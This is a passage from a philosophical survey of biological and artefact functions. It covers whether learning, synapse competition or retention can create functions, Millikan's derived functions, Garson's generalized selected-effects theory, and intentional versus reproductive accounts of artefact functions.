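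She insists on copying because of cases like rocks on a beach. The waves grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, so eventually mostly hard rocks remain. Nobody would say that their hardness is for resisting the waves. Kingsbury calls this sorting, and says the hardness has no function because rocks don't reproduce. If they did, and passed on their hardness, it could have a function.

Her own example of trial and error shows how hard it can be to find the copies. Over five years, a gardener works out how to grow good tomatoes. She first hypothesises that variety A will thrive in her soil as it is. The plants do fairly well, so she changes the hypothesis to say that they will thrive if the soil is more acid. This helps, so she changes it again to include added nutrients. The result is so good that she stops experimenting and believes the last hypothesis. If hypotheses reproduce by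 giving rise to modified versions, the most successful one has no offspring.

Each year's planting could instead be seen as a copy of the previous year's, although last year's planting does not seem to cause this year's. Both come from the gardener's belief, much as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without one being the other's parent. Kingsbury does not think this objection is decisive, because a mother's heart does not directly cause her child's heart either, and hearts should count as a lineage if anything does. She concludes that trial and error may sometimes be selection and that operant conditioning "may well be a selection process".

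Kingsbury's main target is Papineau's claim that learning selects beliefs and so gives them direct functions. Papineau used this claim to solve what philosophers call the problem of novel contents. People have beliefs about protons and microwave ovens, which played no part in human evolution, so it is hard to see how teleosemantics could explain what these beliefs represent. In Papineau's example, a child says "blue" while pointing at blue things, and the approval of adults fixes the belief behind the word. Kingsbury replies that infants can tell colours apart at four months, long before anyone could approve of what they say, so the approval could only fix a belief about the word. And children learn the words of their first language without needing this kind of feedback.

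Many beliefs are also formed without trials. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France comes to believe it. The reader discards some information, such as the typeface, but does not try out the belief that Lyon is the capital and find that it works less well. Kingsbury considers whether learning might select concepts instead, so that beliefs inherit functions from the concepts they contain. She argues that functions do not combine in this way. If a handle, a cog and a blade from three machines fell together by accident and could open cans, each part would keep its function, but the device as a whole would not have the function of opening cans.

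This is a strong case against Papineau's general solution. Even Artiga, who thinks some learning creates functions, accepts that much learning is not selection. The case against counting Eric's lever pressing as selection is weaker, because it depends on whether one press is a copy of another, and Kingsbury leaves that open.

### Garson's reply

Garson agrees that the copying is doubtful. Millikan held that one instance of a learned behaviour is a copy of an earlier one, but Garson suggests that in trial and error an animal may instead keep one disposition and lose others. He thinks the behaviour can still have a function. On his generalized selected effects theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or to persist where they did not. The gardener's last hypothesis could therefore gain a function by surviving tests that other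 hypotheses failed, even if it was never copied.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, say the restriction to things that reproduce is arbitrary. They exclude the rocks by requiring instead that members of a population affect one another's chances. How fast one rock wears away makes no difference to the others. Eric's dispositions do affect one another, since he cannot press and roam at the same time. In Cross's rule, the other behaviours lose whatever probability pressing gains.

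So the reply works well for the lever, and it removes the need to decide whether presses have offspring. It doesn't help with the belief about Paris, because the reader has no rival belief for the new one to outlast. Garson accepts that animals can learn without selection. If beliefs acquired from books and conversation have functions, they must get them from something other than selection.

### Millikan's second route

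Millikan had proposed another way in 1984. It begins with the chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism that rearranges its pigments. This mechanism does not have the function of making the skin any particular colour. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. Millikan calls this a *relational* proper function, because the mechanism is supposed to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. (Biologists think the colours may also serve as signals to other chameleons, but the example works if hiding is one of their functions.)

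When the chameleon sits on a yellow leaf, the leaf is what Millikan calls the *adaptor*, and the mechanism has the *adapted* proper function of turning the skin yellow. It has this function even if that exact shade never occurred where the chameleon's ancestors lived, because selection favoured the mechanism for matching the skin to the background, which is now yellow.

The yellow pattern also has a function, which is to hide the chameleon from predators. No earlier instance of this pattern need have hidden anything. It gets the function from the mechanism that made it. In the definition given by Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, an item has an effect as a *derived* proper function if

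- the mechanism that produced the item has the function of producing such items and also has the function of bringing about this further effect,
- it brings about the further effect by first producing the item, and
- it produced this item in at least approximately the way in which its ancestors did when they succeeded.

The mechanism hides the chameleon *by* colouring its skin, so the colour also acquires the function of hiding the chameleon. The colour would not acquire an unrelated function that the mechanism performed by other means, such as protecting the skin from sunlight.

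Honeybees provide a second example. A bee that has found nectar performs a waggle dance, in which features such as the angle and speed indicate where the nectar is. The same scheme can be applied to learning:

| | Chameleon | Honeybee | Eric the rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the mechanism | match the skin to the background | produce a dance that corresponds to the place of the nectar | produce behaviour that has brought a reward |
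| Adaptor | a yellow leaf | nectar to the south-east | a lever that brings food when the light is on |
| Adapted function | turn the skin yellow | produce the dance for south-east | produce lever pressing when the light is on |
| Derived function of the product | hide the chameleon | make other bees fly south-east, and so bring in nectar | get Eric a benefit, here food |

On this approach, Eric's habit can have a function even if learning is not a selection process, because natural selection shaped the mechanism by which rats learn. Artiga thinks both accounts of the habit are true. He describes the evolved rule behind operant conditioning as "do whatever gets reinforced". Unlike the rules behind many instincts, this rule does not specify a particular action. He argues that following it amounts to acquiring new functions. Natural selection gave rats a mechanism whose function is to carry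 out a second selection process, which gives lever pressing its direct function.

### Two explanations of novel contents

Lever pressing has a function on both accounts, and Garson and Papineau concede that the choice between them may not be worth arguing about. They still prefer direct functions, and illustrate their view with a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in the rat's brain makes it feed when it sees red, and another does the same for blue. With experience, the rat keeps the first connection and loses the second. The surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, even though rats did not have to evolve a response to these particular objects. When the connection is active, it represents that something edible is present or, on Neander's view, that something red is present.

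Garson accepts that derived functions would give similar results here, but he finds the approach roundabout. Millikan denies direct functions to anything that has not been copied, then introduces another kind of function so that these things can have functions after all. Garson argues that it would be simpler to drop the restriction to copying if it has no good justification.

Roloff replies that Millikan did not add derived functions to repair the theory. Some mechanisms, such as the one in the chameleon's skin, clearly have relational functions. When we say that this mechanism is now supposed to produce yellow, we are just stating what its relational function requires on a yellow leaf. When we say that the yellow is supposed to hide the chameleon, we are describing the next thing the mechanism is supposed to achieve. Both statements refer to the same history of selection. A theory that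 counts persistence as well as copying will need the same distinctions, since something can also persist because it produces whatever suits the circumstances.

This answers the charge that derived functions are an artificial addition. Garson and Papineau's own treatment of another kind of learning, classical conditioning, supports Roloff. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before its food comes to expect food when it hears the bell. The connection forms because the bell and the food occur together, not because the connection has benefited the dog. Garson and Papineau agree that this involves no selection within the dog's lifetime, and they say that the new connection has a derived function. So they need derived functions too, and the remaining question is whether learning *also* creates direct ones.

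#### How far derived functions reach

In a 2019 book, Garson doubted that derived functions could explain very novel contents. Bees can indicate new places because parts of their dances vary, such as the angle and the speed, but no variation in these parts would produce a dance about communism. Roloff answers that this is a limitation of bees. People may have a mechanism whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across. When someone first hears about democracy, this mechanism would have the adapted function of producing a concept of democracy, and the concept would have the derived function of collecting information about democracies.

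The answer removes any limit in principle, but "whatever they have just come across" could refer to several things. A student who hears about democracy in a lecture has also come across a word, a lecturer and perhaps a few examples from ancient Athens. Something has to determine which of these the new concept is about.

Garson and Papineau report Millikan's later proposal that people keep or discard their ways of recognising things by trial and error, according to whether the resulting judgements contradict one another. Suppose someone cannot tell candyfloss from fibreglass insulation and has a single concept for both. He tastes some candyfloss and concludes that it is sweet. Later he tastes some fibreglass and concludes that it is not. The contradiction gives him a reason to drop the concept or divide it in two. The proposal also suggests a reply to Kingsbury, who had wondered what reward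 could select concepts in infants who can do so little. Consistency could serve as the test without any outward reward. But the proposal is only a sketch, and an inconsistent concept might disappear without the remaining concepts having done anything to eliminate it.

#### Drugs and learning

Garson and Papineau propose drug addiction as a case that only direct functions can account for. When an action brings an unexpected reward, the brain releases dopamine, a chemical that strengthens the connections behind the action. Drugs such as cocaine and nicotine cause a release of dopamine without any biological benefit, so they strengthen whatever behaviour led the person to take them. Garson and Papineau think it natural to say that this behaviour has the function of getting the drug. They argue that this function cannot be derived, because the learning mechanism evolved to produce behaviour that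 brings real benefits, and here a by-product of the mechanism selects the behaviour.

Roloff points out that the definition of derived functions requires only that the mechanism work approximately as it did in the past. Millikan had good reason to allow for this, because she regards beliefs as products of evolved mechanisms, and if a belief could have a function only when everything had gone as it did in successful cases, there could be no false beliefs. In an addict, dopamine strengthens connections in the usual way, and only its source is unusual. Roloff concludes that the addict's habit has a derived function after all.

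It may not be the function that Garson and Papineau had in mind. If the mechanism's function is to produce behaviour that benefits the animal, then the habit's derived function is to bring a benefit, and behaviour that gets a person cocaine fails to perform that function. On Garson and Papineau's account, the same behaviour is performing its function. Their example therefore shows a difference between the theories, but it gives little reason to prefer theirs. They mainly appeal to what seems natural to say, and it seems at least as natural to say that in addiction something has gone wrong with learning.

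### One trial, imitation and accident

Many species learn to avoid foods that make them ill, usually after one bad experience. Artiga gives the example of Frederick, a mouse who eats a leaf of aconite, a toxic plant, falls ill and avoids aconite from then on. Rats that have fallen ill after eating a food avoid things that smell like it, not things with the same colour or shape.

Roloff claims that an item can have a direct function from persistence only after several rounds of selection, whereas a derived function requires no selection beyond what shaped the mechanism. Garson denies that selection by learning has to take many trials, and Cross's rule supports him. With a reward of 1, a single press would raise Eric's probability of pressing from 1/3 to 1. Frederick raises a different difficulty, because avoiding aconite had not yet done anything for him when he learned to avoid it. His illness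 explains why he stopped eating the leaves, but there is no earlier avoidance whose good effects explain the present one. We can say that mice have this learning mechanism because it kept their ancestors from eating poison, and that Frederick's new habit derives the function of avoiding poison from it. This is simpler than saying that ignoring the leaves competed with eating them and won because it did not make him ill, which treats the lack of an effect as an effect.

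Imitation also occurs without feedback. In an example Artiga takes from Carolyn Price, a lion cub learns how to hunt, and what to hunt, by watching older lions, long before it can catch anything itself. The cub's skill has not yet brought any rewards, so conditioning cannot have given it a direct function. If lions have evolved a mechanism for learning from their elders, the skill has a derived function. The cub's way of stalking also meets Kingsbury's conditions for a copy, because it resembles its mother's, was partly caused by hers, and would have been different if hers had been. If cubs copy this way of stalking because it fed the lions they learned it from, it could have a direct function as part of a lineage of hunting techniques. In that case the selection took place among the older lions' techniques and not in the cub's own learning.

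Price has used accidents in learning to argue against the view that learning creates functions. In Artiga's version, a mouse named Natasha falls ill after eating blackberries and then avoids them. Acid rain had fallen on the berries that morning, but blackberries are otherwise the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Natasha has learned the wrong thing by the same process as Frederick. If what she is supposed to do depended only on her own history of learning, we could not say that she had made a mistake. Derived functions explain the difference, because both habits have the function of avoiding poison but only Frederick's performs it. Artiga extends this to operant conditioning by arguing that it has the evolved function of increasing an animal's fitness, so an animal can mislearn even when it acquires exactly the habit that the rewards reinforced.

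An accident can also affect the reward itself. A feeder might drop grain every minute, whatever the pigeon in the box is doing. If the pigeon happens to be turning in a circle when the grain falls, it turns more often, and is then more likely to be turning when the next grain falls. Cross's rule raises the probability of turning exactly as it did for Eric's pressing. But the habit persists because grain arrived, not because turning produced it, so getting grain is not a selected effect of turning. This is a problem for Garson's description of trial and error, in which it is enough for a behaviour to be *correlated* with a reward. To keep selected effects distinct from coincidences, he needs to require that the behaviour produced the reward. Turning then has no direct function of getting food. It can still have a derived one, because it comes from a mechanism that evolved to produce rewarding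 behaviour. In that sense, turning is supposed to get the pigeon food, even though it never does.

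## Selection by retention, in brains and elsewhere

Garson developed his generalized theory mainly to explain functions in the brain, where connections between nerve cells compete and the losers disappear. He holds that an activity is a function of a trait if it caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Including retention extends functions to things that don't reproduce, such as synapses, the junctions where a nerve cell passes signals to another cell. Synapses grow stronger or weaker, and some vanish.

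Garson thinks earlier theorists took the requirement of reproduction for granted and never argued for it convincingly. He argues, as he does for learned habits, that whatever makes natural selection a source of functions applies here as well. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles, connect to each muscle fibre. Two weeks later, only one still does. Suppose its synapse stayed because it made the fibre contract more reliably than the others did. Then the synapse is there because it makes the fibre contract, not because it uses oxygen. If a poison later blocks the synapse, its function is still to make the fibre contract, but it fails to do so.

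In one way, retention is simpler than reproduction. A heart is there because *other* hearts pumped, so a theory has to explain which hearts belong to the same type. A surviving synapse is there because of what it did itself. But a synapse can gain a function by retention only if it once worked, whereas a malformed heart can have a function even if it was defective from the start.

### Kittens with one eye closed

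The best-known evidence of competition between synapses comes from experiments that Wiesel (1981) describes in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*. He and David Hubel published the first of them in 1963. They sewed one eye of each kitten shut for its first three months, then opened it and recorded from single cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that receives signals from the eyes. In normal cats, about 80 per cent of these cells respond to either eye (Garson 2012, *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*). In the experimental kittens, most responded only to the eye that had stayed open, and the kittens were blind in the other. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

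A closed eye lost its connections to cortical cells mainly because the other eye was open. If disuse alone were responsible, closing both eyes should have left cells that responded to neither. But when Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes, the cells still responded, and there was no obvious loss of cells that responded to both. They inferred that the connections from the two eyes compete for the cortical cells.

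Garson describes the comparison kittens as reared in the dark, but Wiesel and Hubel had chosen to sew eyelids shut because raising kittens in total darkness was difficult. The difference matters for what the competition was about. A monkey's closed lid lets through about a third of the light but hides the shapes of things, so the closed eye received light without the contours that make cortical cells respond.

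Experiments on monkeys also complicate the result. When both of a monkey's eyes were kept closed for its first month, its cortical cells responded briskly to one eye or the other, but very few responded to both. After many months of closure, a considerable fraction responded sluggishly or not at all, so disuse does some damage too. Wiesel thinks that a cell keeps its connections to both eyes only if the two eyes act together. In support of this, when surgeons gave monkeys a squint by cutting a muscle of one eye, most of the animals could see well with either eye, but almost none of their cortical cells responded to both.

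Guillery found more direct evidence of competition by measuring cells in the relay station between the eyes and the cortex. In kittens with one eye closed, the relay cells for that eye shrank, except in a region that receives signals from only one eye, where they had no competition. Guillery then damaged a small patch of the open eye's retina, which removed the competition for some of the closed eye's other relay cells. Those cells stayed at their normal size, while those still facing competition shrank. Both groups served the same closed eye, so disuse cannot explain the difference.

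Wiesel and his colleagues later produced both outcomes in one monkey. They closed one eye and kept the animal in the dark, except for 57 hours in which the open eye saw only vertical stripes. Afterwards, most cells that preferred lines close to vertical responded to the open eye. Cells that preferred lines close to horizontal, which neither eye had seen, tended to respond to one eye or the other, with neither eye dominating the group.

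This result bears on the function of the surviving synapses, which Garson says is to carry visual information to the rest of the brain. The monkey experiment supports something like this, because the open eye won only the cells for which it had supplied suitable lines. However, a synapse can win a cortical cell only through its effects on that cell, such as helping to make it fire. In monkeys, the connections from the two eyes begin to sort themselves into separate bands before birth, and they finish even if the animal grows up in the dark. Neuroscientists disagree about whether competition causes this normal sorting. If it does, those synapses won without carrying any visual information, and their function is to drive the cortical cell. By Neander's rule about levels, that is also the better description of the function in kittens.

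### Selection and construction

Brains also change without competition. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them gets stronger. No other connection has to get weaker. Garson calls such processes neural construction and denies that they create new functions. If strengthening through use were enough, nearly everything that groups of nerve cells do together would be one of their functions, including an epileptic seizure. As with the leaking hose, an effect would count as a function just because it helped keep its own cause in place.

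Francis Crick complained that almost everyone's theory of the brain could count as a theory of selection among synapses, because every theory has some connections strengthen and others weaken. Garson answers that there is selection only if the synapses affect one another's chances of lasting. By this criterion, there is no selection if cell A's connection to cell C strengthens while cell B's connection to cell D weakens, and neither change affects the other.

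In practice, the two processes often occur together. Antonini and Stryker found that within about a week of closing a kitten's eye, the nerve fibres serving it were shorter and had fewer branches than those serving the open eye. The open eye's fibres were also longer and more branched than in a normal kitten. Some of the open eye's synapses had presumably outlasted competing synapses, while others had grown later into the vacated space. Two neighbouring synapses might then do the same job although only one had ever faced competition. Garson allows that construction can amplify existing functions. But if the newer synapse has the same function as the older one, something must have passed it on, and the obvious candidate is a kind of copying, which Garson wanted to do without.

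Antibodies are a clearer case of selection within a lifetime. The body makes a vast range of them by recombining genes at random. When one binds to a foreign substance, the body makes many more of the same kind. Attacking that substance is then a function of these antibodies, even if the animal's ancestors never encountered it. Because the body copies successful antibodies, they can also have direct functions under Millikan's theory. Antibodies are therefore evidence that new functions can arise within a lifetime, but not that functions can arise without reproduction.

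Gerald Edelman began his career in immunology and later proposed a similar process for the brain, called neural group selection. In his theory, the brain starts with many groups of 50 to 10,000 nerve cells. Groups with different internal wiring respond to the same stimulus to different degrees, and the connections within the group that responds most specifically are strengthened the most. This theory is much more speculative than synapse selection, and the kitten experiments don't depend on it. In 2012, Garson knew of no well-documented case of neural group selection, and noted that Edelman himself supported the theory with evidence about synapses.

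### Hard rocks on a beach

If outlasting a rival is enough for a function, lifeless things may have functions too. Garson excludes Kingsbury's example of rocks on a beach, and small stars that outlast large ones, because they don't form populations. On his account, the members of a population must affect one another's chances of surviving, reproducing or persisting.

Neander suggested putting the rocks in a pile, where the waves rub them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. In reply, Garson borrowed a further condition from the philosopher John Matthewson, that each member of a population must interact with many of the others and not just with its neighbours. Matthewson calls this linkage. One simple measure is

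linkage = pairs that interact / all possible pairs

where *n* things make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one have 45 possible pairs, of which 18 touch, so the linkage is 18/45, or 0.4. If a population needs more than 0.5, the pile is not one. If being a population is a matter of degree, the hardness of the rocks has at most a low degree of function. For the synapses competing for one muscle fibre, the linkage is close to 1, because one synapse can succeed only if all the others fail.

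But the result depends on which rocks we count. Two neighbouring rocks in a row and the rock resting on them all touch one another, so those three have a linkage of 1. Garson makes a similar choice for the brain. He estimates the linkage of the main cells in one region of the hippocampus at only 0.08, but argues that the relevant population is the much smaller group of synapses competing for one target. If we may choose such a small group, we need a reason not to count just the three rocks.

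Critics also found examples in which all the rocks interact. In a 2024 reply, Garson reports that Peter Schulte described rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and that Brandon Conley suggested leaving rocks in a tumbler. Garson accepts that linkage does not exclude these cases.

According to Garson, Pierrick Bourrat asked why the theory should exclude rocks at all, since it could give them functions and treat them as uninteresting cases. Garson answers that a definition of biological function should fit how biologists use the word, and they do not say that a rock has malfunctioned when it wears away. Conley instead concluded from the same examples that functions do require reproduction. He holds that a retained synapse has only a derived function, which it gets from the evolved process that prunes synapses. Garson replies that requiring reproduction does not exclude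 lifeless things either. Mark Bedau had argued that clay crystals can undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner had imagined a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

Harriet Fagerberg rejects the theory because it can give one item conflicting functions. Garson accepts that it can, but points out that traditional theories can too, because natural selection may favour opposite effects at different levels, such as the individual and the group.

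### Is this definition of a population arbitrary?

Bourrat also objected that Garson had simply picked the definition of a population that suited him. Biologists use several definitions, and an ecologist may speak of the wolves of Idaho whether or not they all affect one another. The biologist Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria in a test tube, neither of which affects the other. One divides faster and so becomes more common, which Lewontin counted as natural selection. On Garson's definition the two strains are not a population, so dividing faster does not acquire a function in this case.

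Garson concedes that he had not justified his choice. He now defends it on realist grounds, since selection-history theorists want functions to exist whatever anyone thinks or cares about. An ecologist can draw the boundary around Idaho or around all of North America, but that decision does not change whether two wolves affect each other's chances of surviving and reproducing.

This is a good reason to define populations by interactions rather than by lines on a map. But common descent is just as independent of what anyone thinks, so a traditional theorist can accept everything Garson says about realism and still require descent. In 2012 Garson himself listed shared history as a third way of defining populations. He saw no deep conflict with his own definition, because a shared genealogy is one result of interactions among organisms. Synapses, however, interact but have no family tree, so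 they meet his definition but not the historical one.

The bacteria also raise a difficulty for Garson's claim that his theory keeps every function the traditional theory assigns. If selection favours bacteria that divide faster, the traditional theory seems to give their faster division a function, and his theory does not. He can avoid the conflict only by adding his restriction to the traditional theory too. He would welcome that, since he meant the restriction to help both theories with cases like the clay crystals, but the restriction makes his theory narrower in some cases, as well as wider in others, than the traditional theory as usually stated.

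### Shared resources

Schulte proposed to repair the theory, while keeping functions by retention, by requiring that the members of a population *compete*, in the sense that one lowers another's chances by doing what raises its own. If two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one gains by the same act that harms the slower. A mouse that falls off a ledge onto another also harms it, but not by competing. Rocks don't compete either, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one gets worn itself and gains nothing.

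Garson thinks this is close to the truth but too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms the others in the course of helping itself, although it is not competing with them. He also sees no reason to leave out cooperation, since animals can help one another to reach the water. His amended theory keeps the original definition of a function and adds that a population is a collection of individuals

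- that are of the same type, and
- that affect one another's chances of persisting, surviving or reproducing because, by using some common resource, they affect one another's ability to use it.

Rocks in a tumbler affect one another's chances, but not by using a common resource. The kittens' synapses may well share one. One hypothesis is that they compete for a growth factor that the target cell makes and that synapses need to survive. When experimenters supplied extra growth factor, the separate bands for the two eyes did not form, and when they withheld it, the connections from both eyes decayed. But Garson had also mentioned that incoming nerve cells might suppress one another directly. If the open eye's synapses win that way, and no shared resource is involved, the two eyes' synapses would not form a population under the new definition. His main example would then lose its function, although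 one set of synapses would still have driven out the other.

The definition also still seems to cover some lifeless things. Ice cream left in the freezer too long turns coarse because its larger ice crystals grow while the smaller ones shrink and disappear. The crystals are of the same type and draw on the same water, so water that freezes onto one is no longer available to the others. Taking up water therefore helps explain why the large crystals persist, yet nobody would say that a crystal malfunctions if it melts.

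A synapse uses a growth factor by taking it up, so a defender cannot easily exclude ice crystals by replying that they do not really *use* water. The most obvious difference is that the synapse is part of a living thing. Garson argued in 2012 that a theory of biological function may be restricted to biological systems. That would exclude the crystals, but the restriction no longer comes from the idea of selection, and it would have to be loosened to cover the social institutions that Garson now thinks may gain functions by outlasting others. A traditional theorist may need the same restriction to exclude clay crystals, so lifeless counterexamples give little reason to return to the view that selection for functions requires copying.

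## Functions of designed and manufactured things

Ice crystals have no functions, but many other lifeless things do, because people made them for a purpose. If functions depend on selection, a theorist has to identify what plays the role of selection when an inventor builds the first zip or a factory makes its millionth hammer. Philosophers have proposed the maker's intention, a history of people copying things that worked, and a competition between designs only in the designer's mind.

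On the intentional account, an artefact has the function F if someone designed or made it to do F. Lynne Rudder Baker takes this view in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*. A telescope or an artificial hip is supposed to do what its designer or maker intended, and it malfunctions if it fails to do so in suitable circumstances. Because this standard comes from the intention, a telescope's function does not depend on what earlier telescopes did.

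The reproductive account treats artefacts more like organs. In an example from *Doing Things with Things*, the proper functions of a spoon are stirring and carrying food. On the reproductive account, spoons have these functions because people kept making them like earlier spoons that had done both. Millikan's definition of direct functions already covers such lineages, and Beth Preston has developed the idea for artefacts. An artefact can have a function that nobody planned. Longy (2013), in *Artifacts and Organisms*, suggests that the comfortable shape of hammer handles may come from small changes that people have kept since the Stone Age without ever calculating the best shape.

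Griffiths treats designing as a form of selection. A designer thinks of several forms a part could take, works out how each would perform, and keeps the one that best serves the intended use. The rejected forms are never built, but on his view this hypothetical competition can give the chosen form a function, much as a real one would.

### Vermaas and Houkes's tests

In 2003 the philosophers Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes argued that etiological theories made for biology do not work for artefacts. They judged theories by four tests. A theory should

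- distinguish an artefact's lasting proper functions from the accidental functions it has while someone happens to use it for something else,
- allow an artefact to malfunction,
- require some physical support for ascribing a function, so that saying an artefact has one is not enough, and
- give the right functions to innovative artefacts, including the first of a new kind.

On all three accounts, an ordinary hammer with a loose head can count as malfunctioning. Its maker meant it to drive nails, it descends from hammers that drove them, and its design drove them better than the alternatives did. The accounts disagree about more unusual cases.

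### A prototype that never works

In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga imagines Gideon Sundback, the inventor of the zip, with an early version that does not work yet. Even if it never works, it seems natural to say that this zip is for joining two edges of cloth and fails to do so. The intentional account supports this description, because Sundback made the zip for that purpose.

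On the reproductive account, the first zip has no function, because no earlier zip's success could explain it, and so it cannot malfunction. Even a prototype that worked perfectly would have no function until people copied it.

On Griffiths's account, whether the failed zip has a function depends on what makes a design the winner of the imagined competition. If the winner is the design that the designer expects to work best, the zip has its function, but only because of what Sundback thought, as on the intentional account. If the winner is the design that would actually work best, the zip has its function only if its design was sound and Sundback built it badly, because a hopeless design would not win.

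Designers also carry out real selection, which helps the reproductive account a little. In a case Longy describes, engineers test several prototypes and find that some vibrate less than others. They discover that a certain part makes the difference, which nobody had planned, and they keep it for that reason. Reducing vibration is then a selected effect before the product reaches any customer. But engineers cannot test everything this way. For example, they may design a spacecraft part for temperatures that nobody can produce on earth.

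In Millikan's theory, even an untested prototype can have a function, because the theory also includes derived functions. *Biofunctions* counts human purposes among these, along with the functions of things that people make to fulfil their purposes. Millikan also allows an item to have a derived function that it cannot perform. A prototype zip that fails is therefore still supposed to join cloth, even though the relevant selection took place among the inventor's ancestors and not among zips.

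### A drug with a new use

Bayer began selling aspirin as a painkiller in 1899. Doctors later found that low doses make blood less likely to clot, and they now prescribe aspirin to some patients to prevent heart attacks. Manufacturers make low-dose tablets for these patients.

On the intentional account, the low-dose tablets are for preventing clots because their makers intend them to do that. The account applies less clearly to an ordinary tablet that a doctor prescribed for a patient's heart before anyone made tablets for that purpose. If only the maker's intention counts, the tablet was just for pain, however many doctors prescribed such tablets for the heart. If the user's intention counts too, the tablet was also for preventing clots, but then a spoon would be for opening cocoa tins whenever someone opened one with it, and there would be no distinction between proper and accidental functions.

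The reproductive account better explains how preventing clots became a function of aspirin. It was an accidental use at first, and became a function as manufacturers started to make more tablets because earlier ones had prevented clots. This change has no exact date, but neither does the corresponding change in feathers. Griffiths's account needs a further step, because nobody redesigned the molecule and the relevant competition was among the drugs a doctor might prescribe rather than among designs in a chemist's mind.

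An artefact can also gain a new function that nobody intended at the outset. Longy takes from Preston the example of the pipe cleaner, which gradually became a material for children's crafts. She also argues that an inventor's intention can be irrelevant from the start. In her example, two worlds differ in why the inventor of the cigarette holder created it. In one, the inventor wants to make smokers look elegant, and in the other, to help manual workers smoke with dirty hands. In both worlds, the inventor persuades the same manufacturer to produce it, the same bars sell it with the same advertisement, and everything that follows is the same. Longy concludes that the holder's function in both worlds is to make smokers look sophisticated. People's thoughts still affect an artefact's function, but only through what they lead people to do and say.

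### An amulet

The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people wear to protect themselves from the evil eye. Since there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever protected anyone from it. Artiga uses Preston's term "phantom function" for a function that no item of its kind has ever been able to perform, and thinks a good theory should allow for such functions.

The intentional account allows an artefact to have a function it has never performed. On the reproductive account, protection cannot be the nazar's function, because an effect that never occurred cannot explain why people kept making the amulets. They kept making them because they believed in the protection, and because the amulets have real effects, such as making the wearer feel safe. Longy similarly says that if a lucky charm has a function, it is to make superstitious people feel better. On Griffiths's account, whether protection can be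 the function depends on whether expected or actual performance decides the imagined competition.

Artiga's requirement is hard to combine with Vermaas and Houkes's demand for physical support. Their own theory softens the demand by asking for justified beliefs. Vermaas and Houkes (2013), in *Functions as Epistemic Highlighters*, start with the idea of a *use plan*, a series of actions that includes handling the artefact and aims at some goal. Riding a bicycle to a friend's house follows one such plan. A person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an artefact as its function, relative to a use plan, if

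- the person believes that the artefact has the capacity, and that the plan achieves its goal partly because of it,
- the person can justify both beliefs by evidence, and
- the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan and learned that its designer held the beliefs.

Longy objects that a well-justified belief can still be false. She imagines people who attach pieces of lead to wood to make it sink. According to their best physics, the lead repels air that would otherwise enter small holes in the wood. They are justified in saying that the lead's function is to repel air, but its function is actually to make the wood heavy enough to sink. Longy reports that since 2006 Vermaas and Houkes have presented their theory as an account of when it is rational to ascribe a function, not of what functions are. On this reading, the theory can be right that these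 people are rational to ascribe that function to the lead, even though the lead does not have it.

To support her view, Longy imagines a child asking whether a piece of the lead would get the air out of her mattress. A parent who knew some physics would say no and explain that the lead does not really have that function. But a parent would also say no if the child asked whether a broken umbrella would keep her dry, and the umbrella still has its function. The difference seems to be that other umbrellas work. No nazar has ever given the protection, which is a reason to side with Longy about the nazar, but anyone who thinks intentions are enough to give a thing its function will not accept that reason.

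Artiga's own theory distinguishes paradigm cases of artefact functions from marginal ones. An effect F is a *paradigm* case of an artefact's function if people have reproduced artefacts of that type partly because they did F, and if someone with control over the artefact designs it, makes it or intends to use it for F. Hammers meet both conditions. The failed zip and the nazar meet only the second, so they are at most marginal cases. A totem pole that strengthens a group's identity without anyone intending it to meets only the first. The theory describes the disagreement well, but it does not settle whether a nazar is malfunctioning when its wearer has bad luck.

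### Preston and Millikan

In her 1998 article *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?*, Preston argued that both organisms and artefacts have two kinds of function: proper functions and what she called system functions, which are Cummins's causal roles. Stirring is a proper function of a spoon, while serving as a musical instrument is a system function. Shaw (2016), in *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, lists Preston's theory as one of three prominent forms of pluralism about functions.

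Pluralism explains the history of aspirin well. Preventing clots was a system function first and became a proper function later. A new zip that works has the system function of joining cloth from its first day. But the failed zip has neither kind of function, because it has no successful ancestors and contributes nothing to any system. The nazar also has neither kind of function as protection from the evil eye. Artiga reports that Preston accepted this in 2003. She saw the intuitive appeal of phantom functions but thought no theory could satisfy every demand, so she gave up the demand that a theory account for them.

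Millikan replied to Preston in 1999, and *Biofunctions* reuses parts of the reply. She agrees that there are two legitimate notions of function, but thinks philosophers have found too many cases in which an item has a new system function without a matching proper function. She wants functions described as generally as their explanation allows, so she disagrees with Preston about a dog that brings its master the newspaper for a reward. In her view, carrying things is a proper function of the dog's mouth, and carrying newspapers is what that function amounts to after this dog's training, not a further function.

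She treats noses and spectacles similarly. People have evolved ways of learning to use whatever objects suit their purposes. When someone rests spectacles on their nose, the nose plays the same part as any other object they might have learned to use, so we don't need to add holding up spectacles to the biological functions of noses.

Millikan also argues that causal roles are less definite than they seem. A washing machine cleans clothes, rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Cummins accepted that someone has to choose which capacity to explain, but we must also decide what counts as normal operation, for example whether the machine may stand on a vibrating floor or be filled with hot water from a bucket. The machine alone does not settle these questions. The designer's purposes would, but a pure causal-role analysis cannot appeal to them. This is a serious problem for any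 pluralist who wants system functions to be objective facts about artefacts.

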